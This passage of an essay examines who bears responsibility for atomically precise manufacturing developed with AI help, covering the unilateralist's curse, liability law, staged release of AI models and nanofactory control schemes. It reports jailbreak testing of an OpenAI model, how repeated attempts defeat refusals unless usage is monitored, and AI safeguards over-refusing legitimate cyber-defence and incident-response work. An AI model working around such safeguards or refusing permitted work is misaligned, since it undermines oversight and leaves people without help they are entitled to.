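The real lead could be longer. Raschka notes that companies may reach these scores privately before they release anything. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes an estimate that the gap could widen to about nine months. This would happen as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies make it harder to train rival models on their models' answers.

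But a developer that trails the leader can still be dangerous. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the evaluation company Vals tested AI models on breaking into simulated corporate networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives, and a Chinese model that anyone can download achieved 73%. The Chinese model cost $2–3 per attempt, compared with $17–46 for the OpenAI model.

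The leading companies are also close to one another in capability. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. OpenAI and Anthropic then said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The two rivals had thus reached a sensitive capability at roughly the same time.

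A lead of a few months in AI models would matter little during the development of APM. A rival who got an equally good model 93 days later, and worked at the same pace, would finish 93 days later, a delay of 5% of the 5.15-year programme in the earlier illustration. A better microscope or a luckier choice of molecule could easily make up the difference. The group with the best laboratory might therefore build the first nanofactory, even if another group had a better model.

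Once a developer had a nanofactory that copied itself daily, it could use the same 93 days to build a large manufacturing base before anyone else had a single machine. Premise 4 is plausible if it means that one developer would be alone for some months, but much less plausible if it means years or if the developer has to be an AI company.

### Three ways to get there

If an AI company builds the nanofactory itself, premise 4 holds in its simplest form. The company would have to hire chemists, buy instruments and wait for experiments, and its suppliers and staff would notice. But one board would decide whether to go ahead, what the machine could make and who could buy its products.

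Alternatively, a customer might use a model that the developer has already released to develop the capability. A chemistry firm could ask for a stiffer bearing, a better tool molecule and a control program, and each request would look like ordinary engineering. The developer might find out only when the firm announced the result. It could cut off a customer who used the model through its service, but not one who ran a downloaded copy. Several customers might be doing the same work, so there might be no single first holder, and people the developer had never met would make the important decisions.

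A state could also take control, as the US government did with nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it ownership of fissile material and tight control over weapons information. The pressure on AI companies has been milder so far. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. The two companies appear to be continuing it.

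Scientists who hand a discovery to a state usually lose control of it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. At first he vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, which continued without him.

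States lose control of secrets too. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that five developers can each release a nanofactory design, and that release would do more harm than good. Each studies the question independently and in good faith, and has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one releases the design is about 67%. One release is enough to cause the harm, because nobody can recall the design.

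If N agents each have an independent probability p of mistakenly deciding to act, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This chance rises with N, a problem Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse.

| Developers able to release | If each has a 20% chance of error | If each has a 5% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
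| 20 | 99% | 64% |

To bring the risk for a group of five back down to 20%, each developer would have to cut its own chance of error to about 4.4%.

In this model, the developer with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, even though nobody is greedy or reckless and the estimates are right on average. Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that auctions have the same structure. The winner may have paid too much, since nobody else thought the item was worth that price. Bostrom and colleagues give an example that suits a self-copying technology, the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many Australians could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, decided that a few "could do little harm".

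The formula also shows a tension in the argument about APM. If premise 4 is true and one developer is alone, then N is 1 and there is no unilateralist's curse. The danger then is that nobody checks that developer's judgement. As rivals catch up, N rises, and the danger becomes an error by the most optimistic company. At the present pace in AI, that shift would take months.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies, each of which would work less well for APM than in theory. One is for the developers to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This would often be enough, but people can have the same facts and still disagree. With APM, the facts might also include the design itself, so sharing them widely would amount to the release under discussion.

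Another remedy needs no communication between developers. A developer inclined to release should consider what it would mean if no other developer were, and lower its estimate of the release's value accordingly. Bostrom and colleagues model a simple case in which good and bad initiatives are equally common and each agent's estimate contains a random error. With four agents, each should act only if its estimate is above zero by a full typical error. For a harmful release that each developer would misjudge 20% of the time, this rule cuts the chance that somebody goes ahead from 59% to about 12%. It also lowers the chance that somebody makes an equally beneficial release from nearly 100% to 90%. That is a good trade-off, but the rule requires each developer to know roughly how many others are in the same position, and companies keep that secret.

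The remaining remedy is for developers to let others decide, either by following existing law or by holding a majority vote and abiding by it. If five developers each have a 20% chance of error, a majority of them will be wrong only about 6% of the time. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) until they could discuss the risks. The pause held until they agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. But they were a fairly small profession with little money at stake. Another weakness is that national laws only move the problem from developers to countries, and the most optimistic country then decides.

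These percentages assume that the developers make their mistakes independently. In practice, AI companies hire from the same pool, read the same papers and use similar tests. If all five relied on the same faulty test, they would make the same mistake. The chance of a release would then be 20% instead of 67%, but a majority vote would also be wrong 20% of the time. Outside evaluators would help mainly if they used different methods.

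*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the worry about acting alone is overdone, because people who acted without permission have mostly done good. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues partly concede this, since they say it is not at all clear that their principle would have improved history. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most of his colleagues presumably would not have. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies were so conformist that a push towards acting alone may have been healthy. That seems right, but the historical examples are also a poor guide to a nanofactory design, because a leaked report or an unpopular theory cannot make copies of itself or arm anyone overnight.

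*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that agents who understand their situation can allow for the unilateralist's curse, so people are wrong to treat it as a flaw in all collective action. This is true of the agents in the model, but real companies also have investors, and an investor who gains from a release and bears little of the risk pushes every estimate toward release.

### Withholding is also a decision

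If APM could make cheap solar panels or devices that repair cells, a developer that kept it to itself would deprive other people of them, and some would die who could have been saved. The people deprived would have had no more say in the decision than the victims of a careless release.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 100,000 people whom APM would have saved die for each year of delay, and that a catastrophe would kill 100 million. A year's delay would then save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Because this threshold is so low, delay often looks sensible when the possible harm is vast. But delay reduces the risk only if somebody uses the time to build defences or write rules, and only if no rival releases first, so a developer with a three-month lead can gain only about three months by waiting.

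Withholding a finished technology also differs from never building it, because the developer still has the machine and can use it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that even a controllable superintelligence would obey "a tiny handful of people". A nanofactory controlled by one company would raise the same objection about manufacturing power. The best argument for leaning towards caution is that a developer can normally reverse a decision to withhold, whereas nobody can reverse a release. That argument fails if the developer uses the delay to make its position permanent.

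Cybersecurity already provides a small example of the effects of selective access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model that finds software flaws to a group of large American companies. A paper compared 13 of them with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model, according to a summary that Mediafax reproduced. The chosen firms went on to disclose about 36 more flaws each per month, on a base of 29. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the gain shrank to about 40%. Anthropic had picked the firms, so they may have been improving anyway. Still, the firms with access became safer, and Anthropic decided which firms those were. Others benefited somewhat because freelance bug hunters moved on to other companies' software.

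Restrictions can also stop people from defending themselves. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, safeguards on leading closed models blocked its requests for help, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Someone who urgently needed a nanofactory to make protective equipment might have no such alternative.

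### Four kinds of responsibility

People who argue about whether a developer is "responsible" often mean different things by the word. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated its different senses in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with a story about a sea captain. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, but he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. He held the winter storms responsible, and a court found him criminally responsible.

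Causal responsibility means helping to bring about a result, as a storm can without being to blame. Moral responsibility means that praise or blame is fair, which usually requires that the person knew enough and had a real choice. Role responsibility is the set of duties that comes with a position, such as captain, doctor or manufacturer. Legal responsibility means that a court can punish someone or make them pay. A developer can easily have one of these kinds of responsibility without the others.

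| Responsibility of the AI developer | It builds the nanofactory itself | A customer uses its released model | A state takes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Direct | It supplied a necessary tool, but the customer made the choice | It made the technology possible, but officials made the choice |
| Moral | Full, for whatever it could foresee | Depends on what it knew, tested and prevented | Depends on whether it cooperated freely and what it expected |
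| Role | Duties of a manufacturer and of a neighbour | Duties of a supplier: test, warn, watch for misuse | Officials take over most duties; the developer should still warn |
| Legal | Probably strict, meaning without proof of fault | Product liability or negligence, and hard to prove | Often little, because governments limit claims against themselves and their contractors |

The developer's responsibility is clearest where premise 4 holds, and it weakens as other people's decisions come between the model and the harm. The harm does not necessarily become less likely, though, because a customer with bad intentions may be more dangerous than the developer, who has a reputation to lose.

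### What a developer could have foreseen

Unlike a chemist who synthesises a poison knowing what it is for, a company that trains a general-purpose model does not know what the model will be able to do. The company might plead that nobody could have expected the model to design a nanofactory.

A developer would have a weak case for claiming that it could not foresee the general danger. Writers have linked AI to atomically precise manufacturing (APM) since 1986, and AI companies' own leaders publish warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Kahn also sees marketing in the essay, since Anthropic presents itself as the careful company. Whatever the motive, a company that advertises its foresight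 can hardly claim that it did not foresee the danger. Courts also usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it happened.

A general warning that a model might help with any technology gives its developer no particular reason to worry about atomically precise manufacturing (APM). The developer knows that the model could help with APM once there is evidence about that model, such as a test in which it designs a tool molecule that then works in a laboratory.

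Holding a company responsible only for the dangers it knows about gives it a reason not to test for them. Moral responsibility should therefore include a duty to look for dangers, in proportion to how severe they might be. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted something like this duty for cryptography, where they say they test what their models can do before releasing them.

### Many hands and unpredictable machines

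Even a foreseeable disaster may seem to have no culprit. Researchers might have trained the model, managers approved its release, a customer asked for the parts, a contractor run the microscope and a cloud company supplied the computers. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in his work on public officials. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, who may know or control very little, and blaming the organisation as a whole, which lets each member off. He thought people should answer personally for their own contributions, with ignorance and compulsion as possible excuses.

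Thompson's approach, applied to APM, would place the most responsibility on the few people who understood the whole project. Unlike an engineer who designed one bearing, the manager who knew what the bearings were for could not honestly plead ignorance. A company can make responsibility easier to assign by recording, before anything goes wrong, who approved or objected to each step.

Andreas Matthias described a different gap in a 2004 paper on learning machines. We hold people responsible for a machine when they can control it and predict what it will do. The makers of a system that learns from experience cannot fully do either, so he argued that blaming them might be unfair and that there might be nobody else to blame.

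The responsibility gap is narrower here than in a story about rogue AI, because people decide to build and run what the AI designs. Assigning responsibility would be harder if the design contained a hazard that no human had understood, which is possible in a machine with billions of parts. But someone would still have chosen to build a machine that nobody understood. That choice deserves blame even if its particular consequence was a surprise, much as a drunk driver is to blame for an accident he did not foresee in detail.

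### "Someone else would do it anyway"

The most common defence of a risky project is that stopping would change nothing because a rival would do the same thing, which philosophers call the replaceability defence. Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" examines this excuse, with weapons research among its examples. Glover took it seriously, since a person who refuses only to avoid personal guilt may help nobody. But he also showed how such reasoning can hide real harm. In his story, 100 bandits each steal one bean from each of 100 villagers, so every villager loses his lunch even though no bandit takes a noticeable amount from anyone.

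In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people shooting a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that were a defence, neither would have done wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference on its own. By this reasoning, if five developers all released a dangerous design in the same week, none could excuse its own release by saying that the other four would have caused the harm anyway.

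More often the excuse is partly false. In the example of the five developers, there was a 59% chance that at least one of the other four would release. A developer that released assuming another was bound to would have been wrong 41% of the time. If all five reason this way, all five release, although perhaps none would have otherwise.

Even if a rival is certain to follow, the strength of the "someone else will do it" defence depends on how soon. With no lead, refusing changes almost nothing about the outcome, and only Parfit's kind of argument is left. With a three-month lead, refusing gives the world three more months. With a three-year lead, the defence is very weak, because three years is long enough to write rules and perhaps for the rival to change its mind. Current lags between AI models suggest that AI companies are usually closest to the three-month case. A laboratory with a unique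 instrument might have a much longer lead and so a much weaker excuse.

The cryptography case shows how to use the replaceability defence honestly. OpenAI and Anthropic applied it to research, writing that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". They have an obvious interest in saying so. But they did not apply the defence to publication. They restricted access to their findings, withheld their methods and consulted the US government about what to disclose, and they plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027. None of this would be worthwhile if rivals' discoveries made secrecy pointless, so they evidently thought that even a short delay would help defenders.

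Secrecy is less useful for APM than for cryptography. Internet companies can switch to safer ciphers that already exist, but no defence against a nanofactory is ready to install.

### People who had no say

CBS News reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His complaint is about both the size of the risk and who is taking it. A mountain climber accepts the danger, but most of the people a nanofactory might endanger would never have heard of the company that built it.

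Societies allow people to impose some risks on strangers without asking, as drivers do to pedestrians. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that this is fair when the risks are roughly mutual, and that someone who imposes a much larger risk than he receives should pay for any harm. A nanofactory's owner would impose a risk that nobody else could impose in return. Sharing the benefits would make this fairer, but it would not amount to asking the people at risk for permission.

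Asking every individual is impossible, and requiring unanimity would be a mistake even if it were practical. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse also applies in reverse, when any one party can block a good project. If each of 200 countries had a veto and a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial use of APM, the chance that at least one would block it would be 87%.

Majority approval is a more workable standard, but it depends on who gets to vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three agents who could each act alone, two of whom are in favour, while nearly all of the millions of people affected are against. Letting only the three vote seems wrong. It also skews the result, because people who thought the technology too dangerous will have chosen not to develop it and so will have no vote.

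Cambridge, Massachusetts, set an encouraging precedent on a small scale. In 1976 its city council halted some of Harvard's planned recombinant DNA research and asked a board of local residents to study it. The board heard scientists on both sides for months and recommended in early 1977 that the work go ahead with extra safeguards. Most people accepted the result, perhaps because the board could have said no. Cambridge could do this because the laboratory and its neighbours were in the same city. A nanofactory design could be used anywhere, and no institution represents everyone who would live nearby.

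National governments are the closest available substitute. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said in September that they planned to introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to CBS News. A legislature that considered a ban and rejected it would give developers more legitimacy than they have now, but it still could not represent people in other countries, who would bear the same risk.

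### What the law offers

Most claims for accidental harm require proof that the defendant was careless. An exception dates from *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded his neighbour's mine. The judges held him liable although he had not been careless himself. American courts developed this into strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the usual modern test, the activity must create a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

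An early nanofactory would probably fit that description, so a company that ran one might have to pay for harm however careful it had been. Selling access to a general-purpose AI model does not fit it well, because millions of people use such models every day. Under both the English and the American rules, though, a defendant is liable only for kinds of harm it could have foreseen.

The European Union has updated its rules on defective products in a way that matters more to the customer case. Member states must put the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. Several changes bear on APM:

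- Software, including AI systems, counts as a product.
- So do digital manufacturing files, meaning templates that let automated machines produce a physical object. A nanofactory's design files would seem to qualify.
- Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that it caused the damage.
- Member states can no longer cap a producer's total liability for a series of identical defects.

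The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which might exempt some of the models that are hardest to control. Producers can also usually escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A model that designs exactly what a customer requested may not be defective, although a court could decide that people are entitled to expect it to refuse some requests. The Commission proposed a companion law on negligence claims involving AI but dropped it in 2025.

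If a state had taken control, victims would probably fare worst. Governments generally decide how far citizens can sue them, and American courts protect contractors who build equipment to the government's specifications. States have agreed to better rules for spacecraft. Under a 1972 convention, a country pays for damage its spacecraft do on the ground, whether or not it was at fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and received C$3 million. No comparable treaty covers APM.

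### Why compensation is not enough

Liability compensates victims and makes companies careful because they expect to pay for harm. Both effects depend on the defendant having enough money. OpenAI and Anthropic have valuations near a trillion dollars, according to @IT. Suppose an accident killed a million people, and a court valued each life at $10 million, close to the figure American agencies use to evaluate safety rules. The damages would be $10 trillion, and a company worth $1 trillion could pay at most a tenth of them. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. The company should treat a 1% chance of the accident as a $100 billion cost, but it has reason to treat it as only $10 billion because it can't lose more than it has.

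Insurance can correct this for moderate harms. Insurers inspect their customers and charge careless ones more, which amounts to private regulation. But they set prices from past claims, and there are none for APM. They also avoid risks that could bankrupt them in a single event. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed this problem for the American nuclear industry. Reactor owners buy private insurance and share the cost of any larger accident, up to a limit that is now about $16 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, or nearly $190 billion. A similar accident in the United States would cost about twelve times the limit, and the public would bear the excess.

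Compensation also cannot help the dead, and an extreme catastrophe would leave no claimants, court or company. In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial answer. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, he argued, courts should add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. Companies would then pay for catastrophic risks while they could still afford to. The idea is clever, but it depends on near misses reaching a court. With APM, such accidents might be rare, or might happen in a private laboratory whose owner had good reason not to report them.

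## Releasing the capability in stages

A developer that wants to prevent harm, not just compensate for it, can control who gets which part of the technology and when. Staged release means opening a capability to successively larger groups, with checks between stages. Writers on APM proposed versions of this long before AI companies adopted it, but nobody has tried those versions because no nanofactory exists. The evidence on how staging works comes from AI models and a few older technologies.

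### Early plans for APM

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed a way to let many people experiment with assemblers without letting anyone hold one. The assemblers would be sealed inside a very small laboratory. A user would direct the work by computer and get information back, but no object could leave, and breaking the seal would destroy the contents. For work outside the laboratory, Drexler proposed limited assemblers, which might make only certain products or copy themselves only a fixed number of times. These safeguards were mostly physical, but somebody would still have to decide which designs were safe enough to build outside, and he left that largely to institutions that did not exist yet.

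In February 1999 the Foresight Institute brought Drexler, Ralph Merkle and ten others to Monterey, California, to draft rules. The resulting *Foresight Guidelines* separate the products of APM from the technology for developing it. Anyone could have the products unless they threatened global security, but only "responsible actors" who had agreed to the guidelines would get the means of development. Self-copying devices would have built-in limits, such as an expiry date, a record of every copy, or dependence on a fuel that does not exist in nature. Developers would encrypt the device's instructions so that any copying error scrambled all of them and stopped the device. An ordinary error changes one instruction and leaves the rest working, which is how organisms evolve.

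Under the *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), developers would mostly check themselves, using scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments would rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. Jacobstein cited the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) rules on recombinant DNA, which privately funded laboratories followed voluntarily. But the NIH paid for much of the research in that field and could withdraw its money, whereas nobody has that leverage over a private APM company.

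Phoenix and Drexler argued in "Safe exponential manufacturing" (2004) that APM does not need free-standing self-copying machines. A factory can make its parts with a hierarchy of fixed machine tools, each useless once unplugged. Governments could therefore deny everyone the most frightening kind of device while giving up almost nothing. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes them as writing that building anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine "can and should be prohibited". Governments would have to enforce the ban, and it would not stop a nanofactory from making weapons or from copying itself on its owner's command.

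Freitas would regulate the rest by risk, as governments do with things that burn or explode. Anyone can buy a highway flare, model rockets are subject to some rules, and only the military can get high-yield plastic explosives. This seems sensible, but a general-purpose nanofactory might belong in every category, depending on the design file its owner loads.

### A factory that asks permission

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) tried to solve that problem by restricting the file. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, wanted to give almost everyone a nanofactory about the size of a microwave oven that could make only approved products. It would work like this:

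1. The owner chooses a design, and the factory asks a central controller for permission to make it.
2. The controller checks any conditions attached to the design, such as a doctor's request for a medical tool, a payment or a local law.
3. The factory checks that the design carries the controller's cryptographic signature, and refuses to build anything without one.
4. Throughout, the factory reports its own condition. If it loses its connection, it disables itself permanently. The controller can also shut down every factory of a model that turns out to have a flaw.

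Inventors would not need access to the chemistry, because they would work with ready-made blocks. Each block would be 1,000 atoms on a side, or about 180 nm if it were diamond. A block could contain a tiny motor or computer but no machinery for mechanosynthesis, so an inventor could design a car or a robot but not another nanofactory.

CRN wanted to share machines generously because it feared a black market. If the first developer kept the technology to itself, others would have a strong reason to build their own. Phoenix and Treder thought a second project would be much easier than the first and much more dangerous. The Kurzweil Library's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* reports CRN's conclusion that an early, closely guarded international programme would probably keep the most control in the long run.

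A "single, trustworthy, international administration" would therefore provide the check, and everyone else would be denied the ability to make unapproved things. In *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of MNT*, Treder guessed that creating such a body might take twenty years. In *Nanotechnology and the Potential for Global Governance* (2008), he admitted that most people had dismissed the idea in 2003 "as unachievable, ill-advised, or both". He was cautiously optimistic that attitudes were changing, but no such body exists now.

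The technical half of the plan also has a weakness. Phoenix and Treder thought the controls could be "virtually unbreakable", and pointed to the cryptography in smart cards, phones and copy protection. But film studios began selling encrypted DVDs in 1996, and programmers had broken the encryption by 1999. In 2007 hackers got the first iPhone to run unapproved software within weeks of its release.

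Breaking the restrictions on one nanofactory would be more serious than breaking a DVD's encryption to pirate a film, because it could produce an unrestricted machine that builds more unrestricted machines. Remote shutdown would not help, since it reaches only factories that are still connected. The central controller is also a risk, because anyone who stole its signing keys could approve any design for every factory in the world.

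Restrictions inside machines can still be useful. Many colour photocopiers detect a pattern of small rings on banknotes and block the copy. This stops many casual forgers, though not professionals, who use other equipment. A small amount of forgery is tolerable, so a check that works most of the time is good enough for banknotes. It would be good enough for a nanofactory only if a single failure could not spread.

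### From GPT-2 to structured access

The first well-known staged release of an AI model began in February 2019. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, and worried that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI worked with outside researchers on misuse and on detecting machine-written text.

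OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The restriction had already failed in one sense by then, because in August two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 of computing credit. GPT-2 also turned out to be fairly harmless, so its release is weak evidence about whether staging can prevent a disaster. OpenAI could stop before the next stage but could not undo an earlier one, since anyone could download the parameters.

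Structured access removes that limitation. The developer keeps the model on its own computers, and users send requests to it. OpenAI offered GPT-3 this way in 2020, and the researcher Toby Shevlane set out the general case for the approach in 2022. The developer can refuse a request, record it, close a user's account, or change or withdraw the model.

In 2023, Meta sent the parameters of its LLaMA model to researchers who had applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta had checked the recipients, but it had no way of getting the files back.

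### GPT-6 Astra

By 2026 companies were combining structured access with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards before release for a model at the lower High level. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do harm even if it is never released.

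On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold, the first to do so. OpenAI had written the definition and made the judgement itself. It released the model two days later, in this order:

| Who | What they got | When |
|---|---|---|
| A small group of testers, including the US government and companies in a trusted-access programme | Astra with its full cyber abilities | First |
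| Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cybersecurity defenders | Astra, with advanced cyber work still restricted | 3 September |
| Paying ChatGPT users and software developers | Astra, with advanced cyber work blocked | Promised within days |
| Defenders in a further programme, Daybreak Blue | Advanced defensive work | When OpenAI is satisfied with the testers' results |

The dates come from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and Fortune (2026) described the testers. Users of the general version could ask for a security review of their code but could not have the model write an attack, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

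OpenAI extended Astra from selected organisations to paying customers so quickly that it could have learned little about misuse before the wider release. The restriction on cyber abilities, which had no end date, mattered much more. OpenAI had withheld the larger GPT-2 entirely, but with Astra it withheld one kind of use while selling the model for others. This costs the developer much less, which may be why companies are willing to do it.

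Defenders had been getting earlier or looser access for months. On 30 April OpenAI announced that within days it would start giving GPT-5.5-Cyber to people who defend critical systems (Dataconomy, 2026). In August it offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of another model because ordinary models were refusing too much of their legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). TestingCatalog described a related scheme to find and fix flaws in more than 30 open-source projects, including cURL and Python, which much other software depends on.

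Anthropic had already released one model under two levels of safeguards in June, as Claude Fable 5 for general use and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. It covered both versions in a single system card, a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks. Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Having two levels lets a company move a customer between them without training a new model, but an attacker who takes over an account at the looser level gets everything that level allows.

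### How well the restrictions held

OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its safeguards. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These are OpenAI's own pre-release figures, and real attackers may be more inventive than its testers.

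Even with a 91.5% refusal rate, someone who makes ten attempts has a 59% chance of getting at least one prohibited answer, if the attempts are independent. But a serious project needs many answers. Getting 50 would take about 590 attempts and leave roughly 540 refusals in the developer's records. A developer that reads its records could close the account long before the project was finished. Refusals and monitoring are therefore much stronger together than either is alone.

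The safeguards also get in the way of honest users. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse, including work unrelated to security. ChatGPT might ask the user to review a flagged action, but a developer's task run through the programming interface would stop. Users also complained about the staggered launch, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised wider access soon, as TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported. The pressure to widen access would be far greater if users were waiting for a cure rather than a better chatbot.

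### Splitting APM into parts

A developer with an APM capability could also release several things separately, and could take some of them back more easily than others.

| Part | Can the developer take it back? | A cautious way to release it |
|---|---|---|
| General scientific help from an AI model | The service, but not what people have learned from it | Early and widely, through structured access |
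| Designs for finished products | No | One at a time, after review |
| Designs for tools and nanofactories | No | Last, if ever |
| Control software | It can stop supporting copies but cannot erase them | Keep it on the developer's computers and send instructions as needed |
| Machines that cannot copy themselves | Yes, by recall or remote shutdown | After trials at a few supervised sites |
| Machines that can copy themselves | Only while every copy is accounted for | Keep them at those sites |
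| Feedstock | Special ingredients yes, ordinary carbon no | Ration special ingredients from the start |

General scientific help is the hardest part to police. A safeguard against hacking can look for attempts to break into a computer, but a request for a stiffer molecular bearing looks the same whether it comes from a student or a secret nanofactory project. Blocking every such request would stop a lot of good chemistry. It would make more sense to watch for projects that combine several unusual requests, such as tool chemistry, reloading and the control of many probes at once. This would catch careless projects more often than careful ones, which could split their requests between several accounts or companies.

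A design for a dangerous product is harmless until someone owns a machine that can make it, but a published design will still be available when such machines arrive, along with every other design published in the meantime. Drexler recommended designing ahead so that engineers would be ready, but this would also prepare people with bad intentions. Reviewers should therefore ask what a design would allow once nanofactories are common.

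Guns made on 3D printers are a small precedent. In May 2013 an American group posted the plans for a plastic pistol, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days before the US State Department made the group take them down. The pistol was crude and the printers of the time were poor, but printers have improved since then, and the government could not remove the copies left on file-sharing sites.

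Publishing only part of a design is also difficult. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out key details of experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. Officials could not set up a system in time to share those details with the scientists and health agencies that should have them. The board changed its mind after the researchers revised their papers, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. A developer that wants to share an APM design with only some people should build the system for sharing it before it has the design.

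Machines are the best candidates for staged release because someone has to make, deliver and power them. A developer could place ten at supervised hospitals or factories, watch what happened for a year, and then decide about the next hundred. If something went wrong, it could collect them. This works only if the machines cannot copy themselves, since a self-copying machine spreads almost as easily as a file. A nanofactory that could not copy itself would still provide most of the benefit, because a hospital needs only its products.

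Enforcement is the hard part. A machine that can make any small part can make the parts of another nanofactory, so its maker would have to rule out a whole class of components, as CRN did with its blocks. Nobody knows whether engineers could cleanly separate those components from the permitted ones in a real machine.

A designer can also control a machine by making it need a rare material. This gets around the problem, which Jacobstein pointed out, that carbon is everywhere, so governments could not restrict APM by limiting access to its raw material, as they partly do for nuclear weapons with fissile material. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls this design the vitamin architecture, after the substances that animals need but cannot make. It treats this as separate from the broadcast architecture, in which a machine stores no instructions and works only while someone sends them. If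 a machine used both, a thief would have to steal both the rare material and the instructions.

A vitamin gives more protection when the machine uses more of it. If the vitamin makes up one part in a million of a nanofactory's weight, a single stolen gram is enough for a tonne of nanofactories. At one part in a hundred, the same tonne would take 10 kg, which is easier to keep track of.

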